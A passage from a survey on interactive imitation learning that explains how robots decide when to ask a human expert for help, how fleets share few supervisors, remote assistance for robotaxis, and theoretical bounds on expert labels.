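The single threshold leads to four switches and two expert actions, a burden of 4L + 2. The stricter rule leads to two switches and six expert actions, a burden of 2L + 6. The two burdens are equal at L = 2, so the stricter rule saves time if a switch takes longer than two actions. The example assumes that the discrepancy is the same no matter who is in control.

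Engineers call a gap between two switching levels hysteresis. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C so that the boiler doesn't constantly start and stop.

LazyDAgger makes two further changes to SafeDAgger. While the expert is in control, it measures the discrepancy between the learner's and the expert's actions instead of predicting it, so an underestimate cannot end the intervention too soon. During training, it adds random noise to the expert's actions before the robot carries them out, but records the original actions as labels. The noise pushes the robot into nearby states the expert would not otherwise have visited, so the data covers a wider area around the point where the learner needed help.

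Hoque and colleagues tested LazyDAgger on three simulated walking robots, with a program as the expert. It switched 79% less often than SafeDAgger on HalfCheetah, 56% less often on the two-legged Walker2D and 46% less often on the four-legged Ant. The trained policies did at least as well as those from SafeDAgger. On HalfCheetah, LazyDAgger had the lower burden at any latency. On the other two robots it needed more expert actions, and its burden was lower only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions on Walker2D or 7.6 on Ant. An action in these simulators lasts a small fraction of a second, so a switch to a human expert would easily take longer than that.

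Removing the noise made the learner worse on all three robots. Using predictions to decide when to return control made it worse on HalfCheetah and Ant but had little effect on Walker2D.

The same study tested a real two-armed robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align its corners and fold it into a triangle. A human helped by clicking where the robot should grip the cloth and dragging to show where to pull it. The policy had trained on 20 demonstrations and did not learn further during the test. Each method had ten trials of up to 15 actions.

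| Method | Successes | Switches in total | Expert actions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 of 10 | none | none |
| SafeDAgger | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 |

The break-even latency is the value of L at which the two gated methods have the same burden:

53L + 34 = 21L + 43, so 32L = 9 and L = 9/32 ≈ 0.28.

LazyDAgger therefore had the lower burden if a switch took longer than about a quarter of an action. The comparison understates LazyDAgger's advantage, because SafeDAgger succeeded only twice. With L = 1, SafeDAgger used 43.5 units of expert time per success, compared with 8 for LazyDAgger. Half of SafeDAgger's trials ran out of actions because the expert's interventions were too short to get the cloth through the difficult stages.

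However, both thresholds had the same value in the cloth trial, so it did not test hysteresis. Since there was no added noise either, LazyDAgger's advantage came from using the expert's actual actions to decide when to return control. A simulated cloth-smoothing test also used equal thresholds, but with added noise, and the break-even latency was 1.5. Only the tests with walking robots had a gap between the thresholds, with the return threshold at a tenth or a half of the takeover threshold.

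Hoque and colleagues set these thresholds by hand. They started with Zhang and Cho's rule of thumb, which marks about 20% of the initial data as unsafe. They then raised the takeover threshold until the learner asked for help less often but still got enough, and lowered the return threshold until interventions were long enough. Each new setting required another run of the experiment, so with a human expert, tuning could use up much of the time the method is supposed to save.

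### Setting thresholds from a budget

ThriftyDAgger replaces this tuning with a single number, the share of steps at which the expert is willing to receive a request. The program sets each threshold so that this share of the robot's past scores lies above it.

Suppose the robot has visited ten states with these risk scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.40, 0.70.

With a budget of 20%, two of the ten scores should exceed the threshold, so the program can set it at 0.20. With a budget of 10%, the threshold can be 0.40. In general, the threshold for a budget α is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores. The program sets the novelty threshold in the same way and recalculates both thresholds after every run.

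It also sets one return threshold to the median risk of the states the robot has visited and the other to the average discrepancy on the expert's data.

#### Two triggers and one budget

Risk and novelty each use the full budget, and either can trigger a request. In the example, the two riskiest states might also be the two most novel, in which case the robot would request help in 20% of states. If they are four different states, it would request help in 40%. In general, the share of states that trigger a request is

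α + α − (the share in which both scores exceed their thresholds),

which lies between α and 2α. With a budget of 1% and unrelated scores, it would be 1.99%.

In the ring task, Hoque and colleagues set the budget at 1% and measured a rate of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk. They describe both as approximately within the budget, but the total would be 1.94% if the two triggers never coincided. Training totals for the same task suggest that the triggers sometimes did coincide, because there were 84 interventions in 5,847 steps of robot control, a rate of about 1.4%. To keep the total within 1%, a designer could give each trigger half the budget, but the robot would then use less than the full 1% if the triggers sometimes coincided.

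The budget limits the number of requests but not how long each intervention lasts. Those 84 interventions lasted about 49 actions on average, so the human controlled 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps. Hoque and colleagues argue that limiting requests also limits the burden on the human if switching takes much longer than the intervention. That may be true for someone who has to walk across a warehouse to take over, but not for someone already sitting at the controls.

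#### When the robot visits different states

The thresholds are calculated from states the robot has already visited, so the target rate holds only if it keeps visiting similar ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and somebody moves the robot to a room with different lighting, where seven of the next ten states score above 0.20. The robot now requests help in 70% of states instead of 20%. The next recalculation raises the threshold and brings the rate back down to meet the budget, but the robot then stops requesting help in states that would previously have triggered a request, even if it still needs help there.

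As the learner improves, the threshold falls along with the scores, as in AIM, so the learner does not necessarily ask for help less often. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could change over time, with fewer requests at night or after training, but leave this to future work.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the thresholds control how often ThriftyDAgger intervenes, so its effectiveness depends on the accuracy of the two estimates. A robot that scored states at random could keep to the same budget. With several robots, someone also has to divide the expert's time among them.

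### Adjusting the signal to the expert's actions

Thresholds based on past data are especially unreliable if the expert starts doing the task differently. The members of an ensemble trained on the old demonstrations will still agree on the old action, so the ensemble's uncertainty stays low. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) presents ConformalDAgger, a method designed for this situation. It keeps the threshold fixed and adjusts the uncertainty signal.

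The robot surrounds each action it plans with an interval that should contain the expert's action 90% of the time. Whenever the expert acts, the robot widens the interval by a large amount if the action was outside it and narrows it by a small amount if the action was inside. The robot requests help when the interval is wider than a threshold τ.

For an interval that extends a distance q on either side of the planned action, the update is

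q ← q + (η / p)(miss − 0.1).

Here miss is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, η is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving feedback at that step. Without feedback, q stays the same. If η = 0.01 and p = 1, a miss increases q by 0.009 and a hit reduces it by 0.001, so the two balance at one miss for every nine hits. If p = 0.2, each change is five times as large, which makes up for the steps without feedback. The full method tracks the two sides of the interval separately.

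#### What the guarantee covers

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average miss rate can be from the target. If η and p are constant and M is the largest possible error, the difference after T steps is at most

M / (ηT) + 1 / (pT).

With M = 1, η = 0.1 and p = 0.2, this bound equals 15/T. After 1,500 steps, the miss rate must be within 1 percentage point of the 10% target, but after 100 steps it could still be as high as 25%. Runs in the main simulation lasted at most 100 steps, and Zhao and colleagues reset the intervals before each deployment. They acknowledge that the guarantee is for the long run, whereas real deployments are finite.

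The proof also assumes that the timing of feedback depends only on what the robot observes, not on whether its interval missed. A person who steps in because the robot is making a mistake breaks this assumption. Misses are then overrepresented in the feedback, which makes the intervals too wide.

Even when the average is correct, the intervals can be unreliable in particular states. An earlier version of the paper, *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), includes tests on share prices in which the program received the true price at only 10% of steps. For one prediction model, the intervals contained Amazon's share price 90.2% of the time, yet the longest run of consecutive misses averaged about 29 steps. A robot's intervals could have the same average but miss the expert's action at every step of a difficult grasp, if they contained it often enough during easy movements. The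 guarantee covers only how often the intervals contain the expert's action, so it does not limit the number of requests or failures.

#### Tests with a changing expert

In simulation, a robot had to carry a cup to the expert's preferred location over 15 deployments, with retraining after each one. The simulated expert also gave feedback at random in 20% of steps. At the fifth deployment, the expert's preferred location changed. The share of steps with expert control rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. LazyDAgger also responded to the change, but used more interventions than ConformalDAgger.

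When the expert did not change, all the methods performed about equally well. ConformalDAgger was also no better than EnsembleDAgger when the robot started from a new position. Its advantage is therefore limited to changes in the expert, which the other methods' signals may not detect.

In one test, a person trained a real robot arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger's requests increased sharply after the switch, while those of EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger increased only slightly. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger policy produced a more distinct zigzag, although Zhao and colleagues judged this by looking at the paths rather than by measuring a success rate.

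The designer still has to choose τ. In the cup task, the robot requested help 70% to 80% of the time with τ set to 0.03, even before the expert changed. ConformalDAgger's miss rate varied little for values up to 0.15. At 0.18 and above, the robot sometimes made no requests and relied on feedback the expert gave unprompted.

### Choosing what share of failures to catch

Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASkDAgger*, object that ThriftyDAgger's request rate does not depend on how well the learner performs. Their method lets the designer choose a target for one of three measures:

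- sensitivity, the share of the learner's mistakes that lead to a request;
- specificity, the share of its correct plans that it carries out without a request;
- the success rate of learner and expert together.

High sensitivity is appropriate when failures are expensive, and high specificity when the expert's time is.

ASkDAgger is for robots with ready-made skills such as grasping and inserting. The learner plans a whole action, such as which bolt to pick up and where to insert it. When it requests help, it shows the plan to the expert, who approves it or provides a correct one. The expert's response therefore also shows whether the learner would have been right.

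Nobody checks the plans the robot carries out without a request, so ASkDAgger also makes requests at random, for example for 10% or 20% of plans, and estimates the missing results. To track a target sensitivity, it resets the threshold as follows.

1. The program takes a recent set of plans that includes enough rejected ones, at least 15 in the robot simulations.
2. It adjusts the older uncertainty scores, because uncertainty usually changes as the learner trains.
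3. From the plans that the expert checked, it estimates the probability of a mistake at each level of uncertainty.
4. For each unchecked plan, it draws "correct" or "mistake" at random using that probability.
5. It finds the threshold that would give the target sensitivity. It then repeats steps 4 and 5 several times and uses the median threshold.

Random requests catch some mistakes that the threshold misses. If the threshold alone catches a share s of mistakes, and the robot randomly requests help on a share r of plans, the overall sensitivity is s + r(1 − s). For a target of 0.9 with r = 0.2, s must be 0.875, so the threshold can miss one mistake in eight. The overall sensitivity cannot fall below r. In a test with r = 0.2 and a target of 0.1, the measured sensitivity was 0.200.

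#### How well it met its targets

Luijkx and colleagues first tested the threshold rule on recognising handwritten digits, a task they could easily repeat many times. With a target sensitivity of 0.9 and random requests for 10% of images, the measured sensitivity was 0.899. Without the estimated results from step 4, it was only 0.628, because the known mistakes then came mainly from the high-uncertainty images that had triggered requests, and the program therefore set the threshold too high. Without the adjustment in step 2, sensitivity was 0.880, and most of the shortfall came early in training.

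High sensitivity required many unnecessary requests. The published figures imply a specificity of about 0.55 at the sensitivity target of 0.9, so the program requested labels for about 45% of the images it would have classified correctly. ASkDAgger can track a target for sensitivity or specificity, but the quality of the uncertainty score limits how high one can be at a given level of the other.

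The method also kept sensitivity near 0.9 in simulated packing and sorting tasks, with 300 demonstrations per policy, and on a real arm that inserted bolts into a model engine, with 150 demonstrations. These results are measured averages, taken over the latest 50 mistakes in the robot tests, and have no formal guarantee. If the learner is confident in a wrong plan, the threshold will not catch it, and a random request will catch it only 10% or 20% of the time.

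In the engine task, the expert took 3.7 seconds on average to approve a plan and 7.0 seconds to provide a correct one. When Luijkx and colleagues included the time for computation, movement and resetting the task, the totals were about 37 and 40 seconds, so approval reduced the expert's effort but hardly sped up data collection. The expert also has to judge each plan before the robot moves, which is practical for choosing a bolt but not for steering a car.

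### Keeping the same settings

Reward-DAgger avoids resetting thresholds because its signal, task progress, does not depend on the learner. Li and colleagues measure whether progress is rising or falling with a correlation that ranges from −1 to 1, calculated over a short period to detect drops and a longer one to detect stalls. The gate uses two period lengths, two correlation thresholds and a minimum drop size.

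To choose these five numbers, Li and colleagues compared 3,600 combinations on recorded successes and failures. They selected the combination with the earliest alarms among those that kept false alarms below a set limit. With settings chosen for each task, the gate's best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on all four simulated tasks. Settings chosen on several tasks lost no accuracy on tasks left out of the selection, and alarms came only slightly later. Li and colleagues then used one combination chosen in simulation for four tasks on a real arm, without further tuning.

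With fixed settings, the learner asks the expert to take over less often as it improves, which a quantile threshold does not ensure. But fixed settings don't limit the number of requests if the learner gets worse, so an expert with little time would still need a budget.

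## Sharing a few supervisors among many robots

When one person supervises several robots, two may need help at the same time, and a separate budget for each robot does not determine which one the person should help. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) define the problem for N robots and M people, where M is much smaller than N. At every step, an allocation rule assigns people to robots, with at most one person per robot and one robot per person. All the robots run the same policy, so a demonstration given to one can improve the rest.

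### How waiting time grows

Suppose one person supervises ten robots and takes an average of one minute to deal with a request. A robot that requests help stops and waits its turn. Once helped, it works alone for a while before asking again. Queueing theory gives the averages below, assuming that requests are independent and that both the time the person takes to help and the time a robot works alone are exponentially distributed.

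| Average time a robot works between requests | Share of the person's time in use | Average wait for help | Robots waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 min | 24% | 16 s | 0.1 |
| 20 min | 46% | 39 s | 0.3 |
| 10 min | 79% | 1 min 44 s | 1.4 |
| 5 min | 98% | 4 min 11 s | 4.1 |

If robots ask for help every 20 minutes instead of every 40, the average wait rises by only 23 seconds. If they ask every 5 minutes instead of every 10, it rises by almost two and a half minutes, and about four of the ten robots are then standing still at any moment.

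Robots also wait less when supervisors share them. If two people each look after ten robots, with ten minutes between requests, the average wait is 1 minute 44 seconds. If they share all 20 robots, the wait falls to 1 minute 5 seconds, because neither person sits idle while the other has a queue.

### Three robots and a memory game

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger, which requests help in novel or risky states, with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots on the ring-and-peg task. When no robot was requesting help, the participants played a card-matching memory game. When a request came, they paused the game, helped every robot in the queue, and then resumed playing. With HG-DAgger they did not play, because they had to watch all three robots. Each method ran for 350 steps.

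| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Human actions | Idle steps per robot | Pairs found in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 25.8 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 37.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | not reported | did not play |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 38.4 | 17.7 |

SafeDAgger interrupted participants almost three times as often as ThriftyDAgger, and its robots completed a third as many tasks. With HG-DAgger, participants gave the robots their full attention and still completed no more tasks than with LazyDAgger. They reported more frustration and mental load with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger.

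LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger made a similar number of requests, and interventions lasted about 22 actions under both methods, so ThriftyDAgger probably completed more tasks because it asked for help at better moments. Its three robots still took up 51% of the person's time. At that rate, six robots would have left no time for the game, and any additional robots would have spent much of their time waiting.

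### Learning which robot a person would choose

A person watching four robots can usually tell which one needs help most, but may lose track with twelve. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained a program to make that choice as the person would. The program records which of four robots the person decides to control, and learns a score φ(s) for each robot's state s. It assumes that the person picks robot i with probability

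exp(φ(sᵢ)) / [exp(φ(s₁)) + … + exp(φ(sₙ))].

If one robot scores 2 and the other three score 0, the person picks the first with probability 7.39 / 10.39, or 71%. With twelve robots, the program calculates all twelve scores and switches the person to the robot with the highest score.

The formula compares robots with one another because a robot that the person passed over may also have needed help, only less urgently. A simple classifier that learns to separate chosen robots from the others would treat the passed-over robot as if it were doing fine. In simulation, Swamy and colleagues replaced the person with a program whose true scores they knew. Their model picked the same robot out of twelve as the program did 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the classifier.

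Twelve people then guided twelve simulated robots through a video game with hazards. The robots did significantly better when the program chose which robot each participant controlled, switching every 15 steps, than when participants chose for themselves. In a pilot, the program only highlighted the robot it recommended, which tended to confuse people. Retraining the robots on the new demonstrations did not significantly improve their policy. In a small test on real hardware, one of the researchers drove laps with up to three wheeled robots.

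This approach does not need to estimate novelty or risk, but it copies the person's habits, including any bad ones. The person is also always driving one robot or another, so the approach can raise the fleet's performance but does not save labour.

### Ranking robots by need

Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods that calculate each robot's priority from signals such as novelty and risk. They assign available supervisors to the robots with the highest priority. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum number of steps, which prevents rapid switching, and stays longer if the robot's priority remains high. Robots with a priority of zero get no help, even if a supervisor is available.

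The helper may have to drive the robot remotely or physically reset it, for example by standing it up after a fall. Only remote driving provides training data. The program adds the helper's driving actions from every robot to one dataset and retrains the shared policy on all of it.

A gate for a single robot needs only a yes or a no, but a fleet needs an order. Hoque and colleagues therefore had to adapt ThriftyDAgger by putting novelty and risk on a common scale and combining them into one number. Their own rule, called C.U.R., ranks robots as follows:

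1. Robots that are stuck and need a reset.
2. Robots whose policy is uncertain, as measured by the disagreement within an ensemble.
3. Robots that are likely to get stuck soon.

For a set period at the start of training, C.U.R. ignores stuck robots. The policy is still poor then, so a robot that was reset would probably soon get stuck again, and people's time is better spent giving demonstrations.

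#### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues compare allocation rules by their return on human effort, which is the expected value of

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

Total human time is the time people spend helping robots, and the 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps. In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and human time is counted in hundreds of steps. Suppose 100 robots complete 2,000 tasks and ten people spend a combined 50,000 steps helping them. The return is 0.1 × 2,000 / 501, or about 0.40. A rule that completed as many tasks with half the help would score about 0.80.

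The return can be high even when the fleet is doing poorly. If the robots completed only 1,000 tasks but people helped for just 100 steps, the return would be 0.1 × 1,000 / 2 = 50. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the number of tasks completed. It also leaves out the burden of switching, because Hoque and colleagues assume that people understand each robot's situation at once and move between robots without delay. In LazyDAgger's formula, by contrast, every switch adds to the supervisor's burden.

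#### Results with 100 simulated robots and four real arms

The main tests ran 100 simulated robots for 10,000 steps, with ten programs in place of human supervisors. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. On all three, C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other rules and had a higher return on human effort, by a factor of up to 8.8. Its margin was smaller on the cube task, where it also needed more resets. Hoque and colleagues suggest that this task was too hard for the robots to do alone in the available time, so resets only gave them more chances to drop the cube.

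Two people also supervised four real robot arms that pushed a small block to a target. C.U.R. was again the best rule, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which can raise an ensemble's disagreement even when the robot does not need help.

### When supervisors do the task differently

Having several supervisors makes disagreement about the correct action more likely, since each may have their own way of doing the task. *IIFL* (Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning; Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) uses a policy that can represent several correct actions. Its network takes a state and an action and outputs a number called the energy, which is lower for better actions. Passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right can both have low energy, whereas an ordinary policy may average the two and head for the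 obstacle.

To estimate uncertainty, the program trains two of these networks and compares the probabilities they give to each action. If p and q are the two probabilities of an action, the difference between the networks is the sum over all actions of

(p − q) ln(p / q).

If both networks give left and right a 50% chance each, the sum is 0, even though actions drawn from the two networks might differ. If one network gives left a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, the sum is 3.5. Robots whose uncertainty is above a threshold come first, from most to least uncertain, followed by stuck robots.

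Datta and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated arms that had to stack cubes. The ten supervising programs followed four different strategies, each grasping the cube by a different face. IIFL completed 26.7 tasks on average, compared with 7.0 for the same allocation rule with ordinary policies. With random assignment of supervisors, the arms completed none. The policies did not learn further during this test, so the difference between IIFL and random assignment came from which arms received help.

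In a test with four real robot arms, two people pushed cubes around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person went clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

| Method | Tasks completed | Resets | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no remote driving | 2.0 | 51.0 | not applicable |
| Ordinary policy with remote driving | 7.0 | 47.3 | 0.13 |
| Energy-based policy, no remote driving | 20.3 | 35.3 | not applicable |
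| IIFL | 36.3 | 37.0 | 0.71 |

Much of the improvement came from the type of policy, since the energy-based policy did better without remote driving than the ordinary one did with it. Help from people raised the number of completed tasks by a further 16 but did not reduce the number of resets. The method also took 18 times as much computation to train as an ordinary policy and 82 times as much to choose an action, which added about half a second per action.

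### Fleets that do several tasks

The robots in these experiments all did the same job. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, which trains one policy for robots doing different tasks. It predicts failures and unfamiliar states much as Liu and colleagues' earlier single-task monitor did, and alerts a person, who decides whether to take over. Sirius-Fleet has no rule for which robot to help first if several alarms sound together.

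The alarm's novelty threshold adjusts to each task. It is a percentile of the distances between familiar states and the typical examples for that task. If people rarely intervene in a task, the threshold rises to about the 94th percentile, and if they intervene constantly, it falls to about the 78th. A robot that is good at closing doors but poor at moving cups therefore asks for more help with the cups.

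Liu and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated kitchen tasks and 10 tasks with a real arm. Over three rounds of practice, the robots' unaided success rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real arm. With human help, they succeeded more than 95% of the time in both settings. The shared policy, trained on data pooled across tasks, did better on most tasks than policies trained on one task each. But people had to watch the whole first round, and only five operators took part, all using the same type of arm. The experiments show that one alarm system can cover many tasks, but they did not measure how many robots one person could supervise.

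### Remote help for commercial fleets

Companies were already using remote staff to help robots before researchers formalised the problem. In 2022, Hoque and colleagues listed Amazon, Nimble and Plus One among the companies whose robots call on remote people for tasks including warehouse work. They did not give staffing levels or waiting times.

*A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that one person may watch twenty or more sidewalk robots. The robot in the title worked in Seoul, where remote staff steered it across every crosswalk and out of jams. The 99.2 percent figure is a poor measure of staff workload, because a robot can drive almost all of its route alone and still need a person at every crossing.

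Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The agents answer requests from the cars rather than monitoring them, and the car can reject their advice. In a letter to the Senate quoted by The Verge, Waymo said these exchanges typically last "only seconds".

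Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on the average time agents spend per ride. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, so even agents who were never idle could spend less than two minutes on the average ride. The true figure must be lower, since agents who were busy all the time would keep cars waiting.

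#### Advice or remote driving

Most of the seven companies told Markey that their remote staff give advice and do not drive, but Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Some of Waymo's US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

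Advice can still cause a dangerous mistake. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore unsafe guidance. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent when it illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

The companies that disclosed average network delays reported about 80 to 300 milliseconds one way. Waymo's typical delay was 150 milliseconds to agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds to agents abroad, who make up about half of the workforce. These figures cover only signal travel time, and a car may wait much longer for a free agent.

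#### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed and some cars held up traffic. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo reported that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and confirmed that cars wait until an agent responds. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA).

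Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The queueing example above assumes that robots ask for help independently. A blackout makes many cars uncertain for the same reason at the same time, so staffing that is adequate on an ordinary day can be far too low.

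Some of the stalled cars were also blocking one another. A comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam. Fleet-DAgger's priority rules score each robot from its own state, on the assumption that robots do not affect one another. They could therefore give a low priority to a car at the front of a jam, even if moving it would free ten others.

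#### Whether the answers train the cars

In Fleet-DAgger, every remotely driven step becomes training data. Neither Waymo's description of its remote assistance nor Markey's report covers whether robotaxi companies use their agents' answers as training data. An answer to a request for confirmation could teach a car when it is safe to proceed, but not how to steer or brake. Remote driving, as with the delivery robots, produces actions that an imitation learner can copy.

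## How many expert labels are needed in theory

A gate reduces the number of labels an expert has to give, and theorists have tried to work out how far that number can fall. They measure a method by its query complexity, the number of expert labels it needs to come within a given distance of the expert's performance. That distance is the gap:

gap = J(π̂) − J(π*),

the extra cost of letting the learner act instead of the expert for all T steps of a task. If m labels keep the gap below ε with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem of a certain type, the query complexity for that type is at most m.

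These bounds cover the hardest problem of each type and usually leave out constant factors, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how many labels a particular robot will need.

### Why it helps to choose the questions

Suppose a car has to learn how close to let the vehicle ahead get before braking. The distance is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the expert's boundary is somewhere in between. If the learner gets the expert's decision at 1,000 random distances, the nearest labelled point on each side is on average about 0.001 from the boundary. If the learner can choose the distances, it can ask about 0.5 first and then about the middle of each remaining interval. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers shrink it to 1/1,024. Locating the boundary to within a millionth takes about a million random labels, or 20 chosen ones.

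In active learning, the learner chooses which examples the expert labels. If it can find the boundary between two labels by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, it needs only about log₂(1/e) labels to reach an error rate e. With randomly chosen examples, it needs a number proportional to 1/e. Halving depends on correct answers. If the expert answers the first question wrongly, the learner discards the half that contains the boundary and never returns to it.

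The car could also ask about any distance. In a control task, the states that matter most are those on the expert's route, which the learner doesn't know. To find out where the expert would be at step 50, the learner has to let the expert act for 50 steps, which uses 50 labels. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) explains why asking about random states doesn't solve this. A learner that has to balance a bicycle would often ask about bicycles that are already falling, when no action can prevent the crash. If the learner instead asks about states it reaches by itself, it can only ask about places its own actions take it, so a car that crashes at the first bend can't ask about the second.

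### Reduction to ordinary active learning

Judah and colleagues let the learner practise in a simulator, where it can run any policy without the expert. They count only the labels the expert provides. Their first method, active forward training, trains a separate policy for each of the task's T steps. The policy for step 1 trains on starting states. The simulator then runs that policy to produce states for step 2, and so on. At each step, an ordinary active learning algorithm chooses which states the expert should label. The method is impractical for long tasks because it needs T policies, and the learner has no policy after step T.

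Their other method, RAIL, trains one policy for all steps. In each of T rounds, the simulator runs the latest policy, and the active learning algorithm trains a new policy on the states that run reached. Early policies may reach many irrelevant states, but each round extends the learner's agreement with the expert by one step. After one round the policy usually matches the expert at step 1, so the next round includes the states the expert would reach at step 2.

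If the learner's error rate is e in each round, each round adds at most Te to the probability that the learner leaves the expert's route. After T rounds, that probability is at most T²e. Leaving the route worsens performance by at most T, so the performance gap between the learner and the expert is at most T³e.

In the table below, N_p(e) is the number of labels that ordinary supervised learning needs to reach an error rate of e, and N_a(e) is the number that active learning needs. The example uses T = 100, a gap of 1, and the label counts from the braking problem, N_p(e) = 1/e and N_a(e) = log₂(1/e).

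| Method | Labels needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | T · N_p(ε/T²) | 1,000,000 |
| Active forward training | T · N_a(ε/T²) | about 1,330 |
| RAIL | T · N_a(ε/T³) | about 2,000 |

The savings assume that the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's. If the best available policy still has an error rate of e*, RAIL's bound on the gap becomes (e* + e)T³. With T = 100 and e* = 0.0001, the bound is at least 100, the largest gap possible, so it gives no useful guarantee even though the learner could match the expert 99.99% of the time.

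The practical version of RAIL asks the expert about one state per round. To choose it, RAIL trains five policies on different samples of the data and picks a state that they often visit but disagree on. In a simulated pole-balancing task, it needed 30 to 35 labels, while learning from ordinary demonstrations took about 100. Chernova and Veloso's Confidence-Based Autonomy learned about as quickly at first, but its confidence rose too early, so it stopped requesting labels before it had fully learned the task.

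### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

Judah and colleagues assume that the expert always gives the right answer. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) allows for an expert who is sometimes wrong. The learner tries to match the action the expert would choose most often in each state.

Suppose the expert chooses between two actions, such as braking and not braking, and brakes in state s with probability (1 + f(s))/2, where f(s) is between −1 and 1. If f(s) = 0.8, the expert brakes 90% of the time in that state. The margin, |f(s)|, is the difference between the probabilities of the two actions, so it measures how clear the expert's preference is.

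The learner estimates f from the answers so far. Let f̂(s) be its estimate, and let Δ(s) be the largest difference between f̂(s) and the prediction of any other model that still fits those answers well enough. The learner asks the expert only if

|f̂(s)| ≤ Δ(s).

If f̂(s) = 0.6 and Δ(s) = 0.3, every plausible model puts f(s) between 0.3 and 0.9. All of these values correspond to braking, so the learner doesn't ask. If Δ(s) = 0.7, f(s) could be as low as −0.1, so the learner asks. Unlike with a gate based on novelty alone, the learner doesn't ask in an unfamiliar state if all the plausible models give the same action.

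The full method, RAVIOLI, applies this rule at every step of a task. With two actions and a finite set F of candidate models for each step, the number of queries is at most of the order of

T·L + T² d log|F| / κ².

Here κ is a chosen margin, and L is the number of steps, over all runs, at which an expert who always took the preferred action would face a margin below κ. If the margin never falls below κ on that expert's path, L is zero and the bound barely grows with the number of runs, so requests become rarer as training continues. But halving κ quadruples the second term, because noisier answers make the expert's preference harder to identify.

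The remaining quantity, d, is the eluder dimension. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of states in which no state's label can be reliably predicted from the labels of the earlier ones. For linear models it is roughly proportional to the number of input variables, but for a finite set of models it can be almost as large as the set.

Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. One answer in the braking problem ruled out half the possible boundaries, but in their difficult example each answer rules out only one alternative model, because each alternative differs noticeably from the true model in just one state. For 10,000 separate decisions, the example has 100 candidate models, and a learner that asks fewer than about 100 questions can make about 100 avoidable mistakes.

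The expert needs clear preferences about what to do only in the situations the ideal expert would encounter. The usual analysis, applied to DAgger, would require them in every situation the learner encounters. Sekhari and colleagues consider that unrealistic, since a human driver may know what to do on a familiar road but hesitate in an emergency.

#### Noisy demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations alone can be inefficient when the expert is noisy. Sekhari and colleagues construct a task in which any method without interaction needs a number of demonstrations that grows as 2^T, even though the expert's preferences are clear.

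Suppose an expert picks the better of two actions 75% of the time and any mistake leads off the right route. Only 0.3% of 20-step demonstrations stay on the route to the end, so the data contains few labels for the later steps. An interactive learner can follow the part of the route it already knows, ask the expert about the next step in several runs, and take the most common answer.

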